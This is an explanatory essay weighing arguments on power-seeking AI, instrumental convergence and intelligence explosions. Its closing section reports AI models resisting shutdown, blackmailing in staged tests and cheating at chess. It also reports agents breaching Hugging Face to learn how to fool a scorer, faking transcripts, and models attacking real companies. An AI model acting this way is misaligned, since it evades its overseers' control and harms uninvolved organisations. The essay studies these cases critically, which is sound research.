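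The number of premises matters too, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. Six premises at 90% each multiply to 53%, but twelve multiply to 28%. A sceptic could therefore make almost any conclusion look improbable by dividing the argument into enough steps. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

The conclusion could also be true even if a premise is false. Someone might build and release a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, for example, without the strong incentives in the second premise. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of his premises' probabilities as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI before 2070, and would add a percentage point or two.

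Soares objects that risk is more naturally described as a list of alternative routes to disaster than as a chain of conditions. Eli Lifland makes a similar objection in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thinks that asking how to avoid catastrophe biases estimates of risk downwards, and would instead ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The choice of question can greatly change the estimate. If lasting safety required five things to go right, each with a probability of 80%, the chance of safety would be only 33%, so multiplying the probabilities would support a high estimate of risk.

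The forecasters' figures provide some evidence for the critics. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports an exercise that the forecasting company Good Judgment ran with "superforecasters", people chosen for their accuracy on past questions. Their figures for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but they put the chance that all six are true at 1%. Part of the gap may be a statistical artefact, because the product of a group's median answers need not equal the median of its members' products. That cannot explain a gap in one person's figures, such as those of the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who also reviewed the report. His figures for the premises multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%.

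Defenders answer that separating the premises shows where people disagree. The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, against Carlsmith's 5%. They were more confident than Carlsmith that people will build such systems and find them hard to align, but much more optimistic that people would then limit the damage. They also differed on the sixth premise, which Carlsmith considers substantially a matter of ethics. Using his 95% there instead of their 40% raises the product of their estimates only to 0.5%, so most of the disagreement comes from the fourth and fifth premises. In his own review, Thorstad disagreed with Carlsmith earlier in the argument, giving the third premise a probability of just 0.1%.

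Carlsmith also warns that estimating the conclusion directly can hide how many conditions it depends on. His list is most useful for locating disagreements, and his 5% estimate is much less informative than the six judgements it is based on. The superforecasters' lower estimates influenced him somewhat, but their written arguments did not do so much.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the idea in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021). In their model, as Thorstad explains it, an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward R(s) in each state s. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state. The optimal policy collects the largest total discounted reward, and V*(s, γ) is that total when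 the agent starts in state s.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there if its rewards were uncertain:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front keeps the quantity finite as γ approaches 1. By this definition, an agent is powerful if it could achieve many different goals from that state.

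A simple example shows why this favours staying switched on. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and then settle permanently in room A or room B. The three outcomes are worth 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and the agent is so patient that the steps along the way hardly matter. Shutdown is the best choice in two of the six possible orders, and staying on is best in the other four. With nine rooms instead of two, shutdown would be best in only a tenth of the possible orders.

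The theorems generalise this count. If the futures reachable from one state include a relabelled copy of those reachable from another, the first state has at least as much power under most rearrangements of the rewards. "Most" means that at least as many rearrangements favour the first state as favour the second. Another theorem shows that, under certain conditions, moving towards the larger set of futures is also optimal in most cases. Models often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so avoiding it is usually optimal under those conditions.

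These are proofs about optimal policies under rearranged rewards. They don't directly describe a trained system, which may fall well short of the optimal policy and may not pursue the reward its trainers used. The proofs also leave out training, which makes some goals far more likely than others. Thorstad gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. If blackmail and murder were added as options, most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one, because his upbringing didn't pick his values at random.

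He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward rearrangements favour going there. If real agents behaved that way, engineers could easily make them safe. But a clever agent might not go there, because it would see that the extra states are all much the same, and in that case counting states is a poor guide to whether agents would avoid shutdown.

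The link from avoiding shutdown to harming people is even weaker. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Power, as they define it, is just as useful to an agent that wants to save whales or help humanity.

The best reply is to add training to the model. In "Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that an agent learns some goal consistent with the rewards it received during training. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This brings the mathematics closer to real systems, but the proof still relies on counting the goals that fit the training rewards, and Thorstad expects many of his objections to apply to such extensions.

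### Objections to each premise, and the replies

Doubts about the first premise concern technical progress. Carlsmith himself raises the main objection to the second, which is that companies might do most tasks with collections of specialised systems, none of which plans strategically about the wider world. He thinks planning and strategic awareness will probably either be useful enough for developers to want them or emerge as systems become more sophisticated. The agents that companies already sell are evidence for his view on planning, but weaker evidence for his view on strategic awareness.

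On the third premise, Thorstad accepts that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree. Even a system that valued green tea slightly too highly would count as misaligned. But the argument works only if systems would accept human disempowerment because they care so little about it or so much about something else. Known failures are far smaller. One simulated agent, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

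Stuart Russell has imagined a much worse case, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to run medical trials. Thorstad put this plan to the language model GPT-4o, whose reply rejected it as needlessly harmful. He concludes that systems with a broad understanding of human language and morality are less likely to take a badly worded goal to such extremes.

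The obvious reply is that a system can know the right answer without acting on it. Training rewards a language model for giving acceptable answers, and Thorstad himself notes that an agent with bad aims may have an incentive to hide them. A well-aligned system and a deceptive one could both have refused. An agent's actions when it has tools and something to gain are better evidence than its statements in a conversation. But if no good behaviour could count in a system's favour, it would be impossible to test whether the system had hidden bad aims. Carlsmith treats deception as a fairly specific behaviour that requires a system to care about getting deployed, to gain enough from it and to escape detection.

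A popular objection to the fourth premise is that many intelligent people don't want to dominate anyone. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that intelligent agents need not become conquerors. Carlsmith replies that both values and circumstances restrain people. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, because it takes great effort and is unlikely to succeed, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Another objection is that human ambition is a product of evolution, which AI systems do not share. Carlsmith replies that power would still be useful to AI systems.

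Training might also produce systems that never consider seizing power, even when they pursue other bad aims. The AI that favours one town's electricity supply could plan cleverly within the grid without ever considering how to gain control beyond it. Carlsmith considers this possible and says it would be great news for safety, since developers will presumably train systems not to seek power openly. He is doubtful, however, because such a system would have to keep overlooking an option that it understood and that would serve its aims, which he calls a "delicate dance".

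The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow makes a more technical objection in "Instrumental Divergence". He argues that agents with randomly chosen desires would have only certain biases in what they choose and would not necessarily seek any particular means. According to Thorstad, Gallow accepts that agents may tend to keep their options open but doubts that this gives them reason to disempower people, since a world with fewer independent agents might offer fewer options.

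*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that resistance to shutdown can be derived without assuming anything about how goals are distributed. If a goal takes time to achieve, shutting the agent down too early makes success less likely, whatever the goal is, so the agent has some reason to stay on. However, the paper concedes that an incentive of unknown strength is not enough to predict what the agent will do, and a reason to keep running falls far short of a reason to control humanity.

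Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two sides. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but says the claim may help little with prediction, because we can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. Money may be more useful for one goal and political influence for another. He finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This links the fourth and fifth premises, since the systems most able to disempower humanity are also the ones whose motive is easiest to predict. People who estimate the two premises separately may easily miss this link.

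The fifth premise is that AI would gain power as well as seek it. Carlsmith lists many obstacles to this, including monitoring, defences against hacking, the cost of computing power and the time that physical experiments take. A hostile system would also face human institutions with other, better-aligned AI. He thinks people might contain a series of increasingly serious failures and tighten the rules after each, much as nuclear accidents led countries to cut back on nuclear power.

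But correction could fail if capabilities rose too fast for institutions to learn, perhaps because AI was speeding up its own development. Systems with long-term aims might also behave well for years after deployment, until people were unlikely to be able to stop them. Companies that paid for safer designs could lose out to competitors that didn't. Fast progress and long-term concealment are further assumptions that need their own evidence.

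Some philosophers dispute the sixth premise, either denying that a future without humans would be a catastrophe or suggesting that our successors might be wiser than we are. Carlsmith answers that sharing power with AI may eventually be right, but that people should choose it knowingly, and under the fifth premise AI systems would force it on them. His estimate of 95% and the superforecasters' 40% differ partly because they disagree about what makes a future good, and further evidence about AI would not resolve that disagreement.

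## The assumption that AI will soon far exceed human ability

People who warn that AI could kill everyone within ten years usually assume, as Hubinger does, that it will far exceed human ability before then. Today's models could not overcome the obstacles that Carlsmith lists under his fifth premise. Someone who expected that progress to take a century could accept every argument about power-seeking and still reject the ten-year timeframe.

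Most warnings about infrastructure would still apply if superintelligence were a century away, because they assume far less capable AI. Disrupting a power company requires skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, perhaps with a person choosing the target. Current models already have some of that skill. Amodei's warning about a swarm does assume further progress, but only over months, and a system can hijack computers without surpassing humans at everything else.

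Speed also matters for Carlsmith's hope that a series of warnings would lead to tighter rules. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that if AI accelerated AI research, each new model would improve more on the last, so people would have little chance to learn from the failures of moderately powerful systems.

### Good's argument and its modern form

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

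The first step follows from his definition, but "unquestionably" goes too far. The second machine might be only slightly better than the first, and the third hardly better than the second. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this point with economic models in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Full automation of AI research does not guarantee an explosion in these models, because good ideas may become harder to find or another input may run short.

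Recent versions of the argument start from a less capable AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human research labour would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Much of the speed would come from the number of AI researchers, since a company can run as many copies as its computers allow. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" because the usual models track how efficiently AI uses computing power and leave out any gain in intelligence.

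People define the terms for AI improving itself in different ways. A note by two researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, finds that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for research done without people. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports industry leaders' claim that the "singularity" has arrived, and defines the word as the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution. By that definition, the leaders could be right even if the acceleration soon stopped.

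### A model of successive doublings

Suppose that some measure of AI capability takes four months to double, and that each later doubling takes k times as long as the one before. The first n doublings then take

4 × (1 + k + k² + … + k^(n−1)) months

If k is below 1, the doublings can never take more than 4 / (1 − k) months in total, however many there are. With k = 0.8, that limit is 20 months. With k = 1.2, the time each doubling takes grows without limit.

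| Doublings | Increase in capability | Time if k = 0.8 | Time if k = 1 | Time if k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 5 | 32-fold | 13 months | 20 months | 30 months |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | 18 months | 40 months | 104 months |
| 20 | about a million-fold | 19.8 months | 80 months | 747 months |

The last column is less reassuring than it looks, because very large gains within a decade do not require an explosion. Even with k = 1.2, capability grows a thousandfold in under nine years, though whether that would amount to superintelligence depends on what the measure counts.

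k also could not stay at 0.8 forever, because the twentieth doubling would take less than two days and the hundredth about three thousandths of a second, which is too short to train or even start a new model. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an even faster case in 1985. If AI researchers ran on the chips they were improving, each doubling of chip speed would halve the time to the next. If the first doubling took two years, all the others would happen within four years of the start.

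Ord's paper defines the generation time as the time one AI system takes to produce an improved successor. An endless series of doublings can fit into a finite period only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Larger gains per generation are not enough, because a new generation every six months gives only two finite improvements a year. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the generation time can come arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over from human researchers, settle into a fast but steady exponential, and level off at some ceiling.

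That ceiling might be far below any theoretical limit of intelligence, for example if the training data lacked the information needed for certain skills. But Ord does not think a slower process would be safe. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

### What would set k

Let E be the percentage by which the monthly gain in algorithmic efficiency rises when efficiency itself rises by 1%, with the numbers of human researchers and chips held fixed. (An algorithm is more efficient if it reaches the same ability with less computing.) If E is constant, then for doublings of efficiency

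k = 2^(1 − E)

Cunningham and colleagues call growth self-sustaining when E is above 1, which is the same as k being below 1. A k of 0.8 corresponds to an E of about 1.32, and a k of 1.2 to about 0.74.

Diminishing returns to research usually lower E, because researchers find the easy ideas first. In industries from farming to semiconductors, E has been well below 1, and steady progress has required ever more researchers. AI research has an extra source of feedback, since better algorithms also provide more and better AI researchers. The argument for an explosion holds only if this effect outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

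A shortage of computing power could prevent automated AI research from rapidly speeding up progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. A million AI systems working as researchers and sharing the same chips could propose far more experiments than they could run. They might choose their experiments better, but nobody knows to what extent that can substitute for running more of them, and one attempt to estimate it was inconclusive. Some algorithms also help only in very large models, so discovering them is of little use until a company has more chips.

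AI may also speed up only part of the work. If training depends on two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them, even making that process infinitely efficient would only halve the total computing needed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls.

The slowest limits are physical. In Ord's example, an AI might redesign the software around a model in seconds. Better pretraining methods take months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Politics can also cause delays. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But revenue could speed up progress. More capable AI earns more money to spend on chips and data, so k could fall below 1 even if better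 algorithms alone were not enough.

### Longer tasks and automated research

METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. In March it corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The horizon is much shorter if the model must succeed more reliably. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

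The shorter doubling time is consistent with a k below 1 but does not establish it, because the model describes what happens when the other inputs stay fixed, and over these years the companies were rapidly adding staff and chips. The measure has also reached its limit. As Ord notes, the longest tasks in METR's set take a person 16 hours, and METR says the set cannot measure horizons beyond that. In May, METR gave the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours. Longer tasks would solve only part of the problem, because a system that never failed at this type of work would have an infinite time horizon but could still be poor at learning from few examples or at other skills the tasks do not test.

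*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects several of the companies' own figures, which relate more directly to the feedback. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) notes that those who work for AI companies signed in a personal capacity.

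According to GovAI's summary of the paper, Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

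These figures show that the companies now rely heavily on AI, but they are weaker evidence that research is progressing faster. Spending measures how much goes into research rather than how much it produces. Anthropic acknowledged in its September post on the pace of AI development that it had used its own models to rate the work. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

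METR has tested the output more directly, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and that each further 1% took roughly 16 hours of human work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a version that people had already optimised, and they made only small contributions. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare such agents to a robot that picks only the low-hanging fruit. The models started from a version with few easy improvements left, so METR was testing them on the kind of work at which Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to be weak.

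### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues combine the available numbers into one rough test. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmark results into a single score. Progress is self-sustaining if

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

The 6.5 describes how strongly the index responds to efficiency, so tripling efficiency would add about seven points. They set the return to research at 1 because efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling every year. One extra index point would then have to raise research effort by at least 15%.

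They estimate the actual gain by comparing two Anthropic models 16 points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and the recent Claude Opus 4.8. Engineers at Anthropic estimated in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out to a gain of about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, so the team concludes that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, though it appears to be strengthening.

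The margin is thinner than it looks from the two percentages. The paper also lists an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so the feedback would be strong enough. But the team thinks the fourfold gain is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling would mean only about 4% per point. The METR note by two of the paper's authors says they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

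Chan and colleagues ask what would happen if AI did all AI research. According to GovAI's summary of their paper, automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands who now work on the most advanced models. A Chinese press report by 董, *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, gives the paper's estimate of the return to research as about 1.2 to 1.9. If AI research were fully automated and these returns held, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

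The two papers are compatible, because one estimates the feedback today and the other describes a future when people are no longer needed. They differ, however, on the return to research. If more efficient AI meant proportionally more research effort, full automation would lead to acceleration whenever the return was above 1. Cunningham and colleagues' value is exactly at that threshold, and Chan and colleagues' range is above it. Small errors in the data can therefore change the predicted result from an explosion to a slowdown, or the reverse. Chan and colleagues also accept, as InfoCom reports, that limited hardware, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion.

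Forecasts have moved towards faster progress. In a METR study of August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that growth in effective computing (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple in speed by 2029. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November forecast by the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had long expected a fairly gradual take-off, but Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as now seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His new view carries some weight because it goes against his earlier one, but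 it is still a judgement about the same uncertain evidence.

### The sceptics' case after 2026

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that nobody has observed sustained, autonomous self-improvement sixty years after Good described the idea. He says that every experiment designed to produce it made modest gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off, and that people devised every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025. He also reports that annual spending on research and development grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

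The sixty years are weak evidence, because for nearly all of that time AI could not do AI research. The MMLU figures are weak evidence too, because scores cannot exceed 100% and gains must shrink as models approach that limit. Rising spending would also fit the opposite theory, since companies would invest more if they expected feedback to multiply the results. If the companies' figures are even roughly right, AI is no longer the passive product of human research that he describes. But his central observation still holds, because no published result shows a series of AI systems improving one another without people, and OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities.

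In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), Thorstad argues that the hypothesis requires growth in intelligence to accelerate for a long time, and that its defenders have not given strong enough reasons to expect this. He doubts it because ideas become harder to find, a single slow step can hold up the rest, and hardware eventually meets physical limits. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear improvement, for example in chess programs.

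Thorstad's point about chess depends on the scale used to measure skill. Ord explains that Elo ratings are logarithms of a player's strength, so a linear gain in Elo is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Intelligence in general has no agreed scale, which weakens both Thorstad's example and any confident claim that intelligence will grow exponentially. His other objections have held up, since Cunningham and colleagues and Chan and colleagues still list the same bottlenecks as reasons why an intelligence explosion might fail.

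The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that even powerful inventions change the world slowly, because companies must turn them into products and organisations must then learn to use them. Adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. The wider economy still fits this description. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. But AI companies have adopted AI within months, and their research departments are where AI helps to improve AI. Slow adoption elsewhere would limit the money for chips, but it would not directly stop that feedback.

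### From software to the physical world

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. An AI that far surpassed people at research might have little power if it could act only through computers that people controlled. Anyone who claims that AI could cause human extinction has to explain how its intelligence would lead to power.

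Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction in their models between the narrow abilities that improve algorithms and the broad abilities that produce value in the economy. The feedback requires only the narrow ones, so AI research could accelerate while most other work barely changed. They consider this more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. Developers can train AI quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. Bengio and colleagues describe current systems as "jagged" because they answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count objects in a picture or reason about physical space.

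The gap might close by itself if an AI set to improve its benchmark scores discovered how to learn from very few examples, which would help with nearly every kind of work. Models trained mainly on programming should then improve about as fast as they do at programming in jobs where feedback is slow and errors are costly, such as running an unfamiliar laboratory or maintaining a factory. AI-led projects should also shorten the time from a design to a working chip, medicine or power station, which depends on more than fast thinking because concrete must set and cells must grow.

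Even that would show only that AI is useful in the physical world while people cooperate. An AI could pay or persuade people to act for it, but those people could stop once they understood the purpose. Evidence for the extinction claim would have to show that an AI could maintain its computers and electricity supply after people tried to cut them off. Attacks on infrastructure don't require that independence, because power companies have already connected much of their equipment to computers. Faster progress in software alone could therefore make those attacks more likely while adding much less to the risk of extinction.

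## What AI systems have done in tests and real incidents

If capable AI systems tend to seek power, weaker ones might already show early signs, such as resisting shutdown, deceiving people or gaining unauthorised access. In 2025 researchers looked for these signs in staged experiments. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that AI agents had targeted real organisations or people during tests of hacking skill.

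### Staged experiments

In a shutdown experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, AI models worked through a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned each model that requesting the next question would run a script to switch it off. The team counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later questions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reports that models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly instructed not to.

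Schlatter and colleagues concluded that some leading systems may resist shutdown in some situations, and that this resistance may be difficult to eliminate. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also separates the claim that some current systems resist in some situations from the much stronger claim that future systems will resist when doing so would lead to an existential catastrophe. A test with maths problems provides direct evidence only about the weaker claim.

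Summerfield and colleagues suspect that conflicting instructions explain the behaviour. A model told to answer as many questions as possible, and also to let itself be switched off, may follow the two instructions inconsistently. It might be just as inconsistent in choosing between two desserts if its instructions favoured one and other information favoured the other, which nobody would find alarming. But a model that avoided shutdown just so it could finish the questions would be doing what instrumental convergence predicts. Stating clearly which instruction takes priority would help to separate the two explanations, because the model should then comply if the conflict was the only cause. The most worrying cases are therefore those in which models overwrote the command against an explicit instruction.

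Anthropic's 2025 study of what it called agentic misalignment tested AI models as assistants at fictional companies. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of the study. In one scenario, the model learned from emails that an employee who might block its objective was having an affair. The study found that models from every major provider tested showed some willingness to do harm. They resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, to actions that could lead to death. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use.

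According to Summerfield and colleagues, the study's supplementary materials acknowledge that the blackmail scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The scenario therefore shows that models can choose blackmail when little else would work. Experimenters would need a comparison version with an honest way to reach the goal to find out how often models would choose blackmail otherwise.

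In one experiment, AI models played chess against Stockfish, a powerful chess program. Some cheated by altering the record of the board, especially after the experimenters told them that they could not win by normal play. OpenAI's o3 tried this in 74% of games and DeepSeek's R1 in 8%. Summerfield and colleagues accept the conclusion for o3, but they object that the study also counted unexpected moves as hacking, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, when it might just have been playing badly.

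Summerfield and colleagues, who worked at AISI, compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Enthusiastic researchers collected striking anecdotes of apes using signs. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with a chimpanzee named Nim and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. An elaborate story about an affair and a threatened goal might prompt a model in a similar way. They also compare a language model, which can play many roles, to an actor who does not become a gangster by playing one.

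Anecdotes about AI also lose their context as people repeat them. In one well-known story, GPT-4 posed as a blind person to trick a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle designed to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model. Summerfield and colleagues want experiments with control conditions, stated hypotheses and measured rates because they take the risk of scheming by AI seriously. They do not conclude that such scheming is impossible or even unlikely.

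An AI system's unwanted action may have one cause or several. Experimenters can test for each possible cause by changing one condition and running the same model again.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result if this is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Badly specified or impossible task | Make the task solvable and state what is off limits | The behaviour mostly stops |
| Configuration error that misleads the model | Give clear evidence that the systems are real | The behaviour mostly stops |
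| Imitation of a role or of other agents | Keep the same choice but remove the dramatic story or the other agents | The behaviour becomes much rarer |
| A lasting goal of the model's own | End the task, or let it succeed, and leave the tools available | The model keeps working towards the same end, in unrelated tasks too |

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one assigned flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the assigned flaw, which means the task was impossible for many agents.

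OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at the safety organisation Redwood Research.) About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and gained access to private databases and code.

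Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags. But because of the ExploitGym paper, they expected a scorer that would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool this scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI was not using one, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags.

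Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 66 as more broadly interested in shared infrastructure or login details, and 21 as interested in helping other agents. The interest in infrastructure and login details comes closest to the resource-gathering that instrumental convergence predicts. The agents sought access partly because it might be useful later, although they still intended to use it to cheat on the test.

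In July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the agents might not have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The later investigation supports part of this view. One agent refused to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the others whether it could email a researcher to ask for access to data, but dropped the idea after one of them objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security).

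But Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, yet rarely stopped for that reason. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried to. Agents also faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. All the faked parts the investigators found were tests of a way to deceive the scorer, and agents seldom wrote about hiding anything from people.

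The agents' choices had little to do with why the attack faded. Early on 12 July, many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

OpenAI had already tried to contain its agents and failed. Agents in training had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and in early July their traffic caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, replaced the affected system on 6 July and wiped the messages. It restarted its experiments on 7 July, and by the next day new agents were communicating again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

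OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. OpenAI had run the models with reduced safeguards, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails in the company's public products would have detected the attack. That claim leaves open whether anyone would have intervened in time.

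The impossible tasks explain why so many agents looked for ways to cheat, but not why agents continued after writing that the attack was out of bounds. Imitation may have contributed, since over 90% of the agents active on the board at the time joined the attack, and one researcher said that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. The investigators could explain the attack without assuming that the agents had a goal beyond the test, but they could not rule out such a goal by experiment because they had no access to the research model behind about 95% of the attackers. Their inquiry did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

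The investigators also had only six days on OpenAI's premises and more text than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that made up the other 5% or so of the attackers. It made errors that they overlooked for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts of messages are therefore more reliable than the classifications of motive.

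### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

The Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models were looking for a flag in a fictional scenario. They had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had left the connection open.

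In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and accessed several hundred rows of its data. The model identified the company as real and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The registry's automated security removed the package after about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into a third company, then identified its target as real and stopped. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

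In July Anthropic attributed the attacks mainly to operational failures and said the models believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. By then it had also found a fourth case, from January, among transcripts its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

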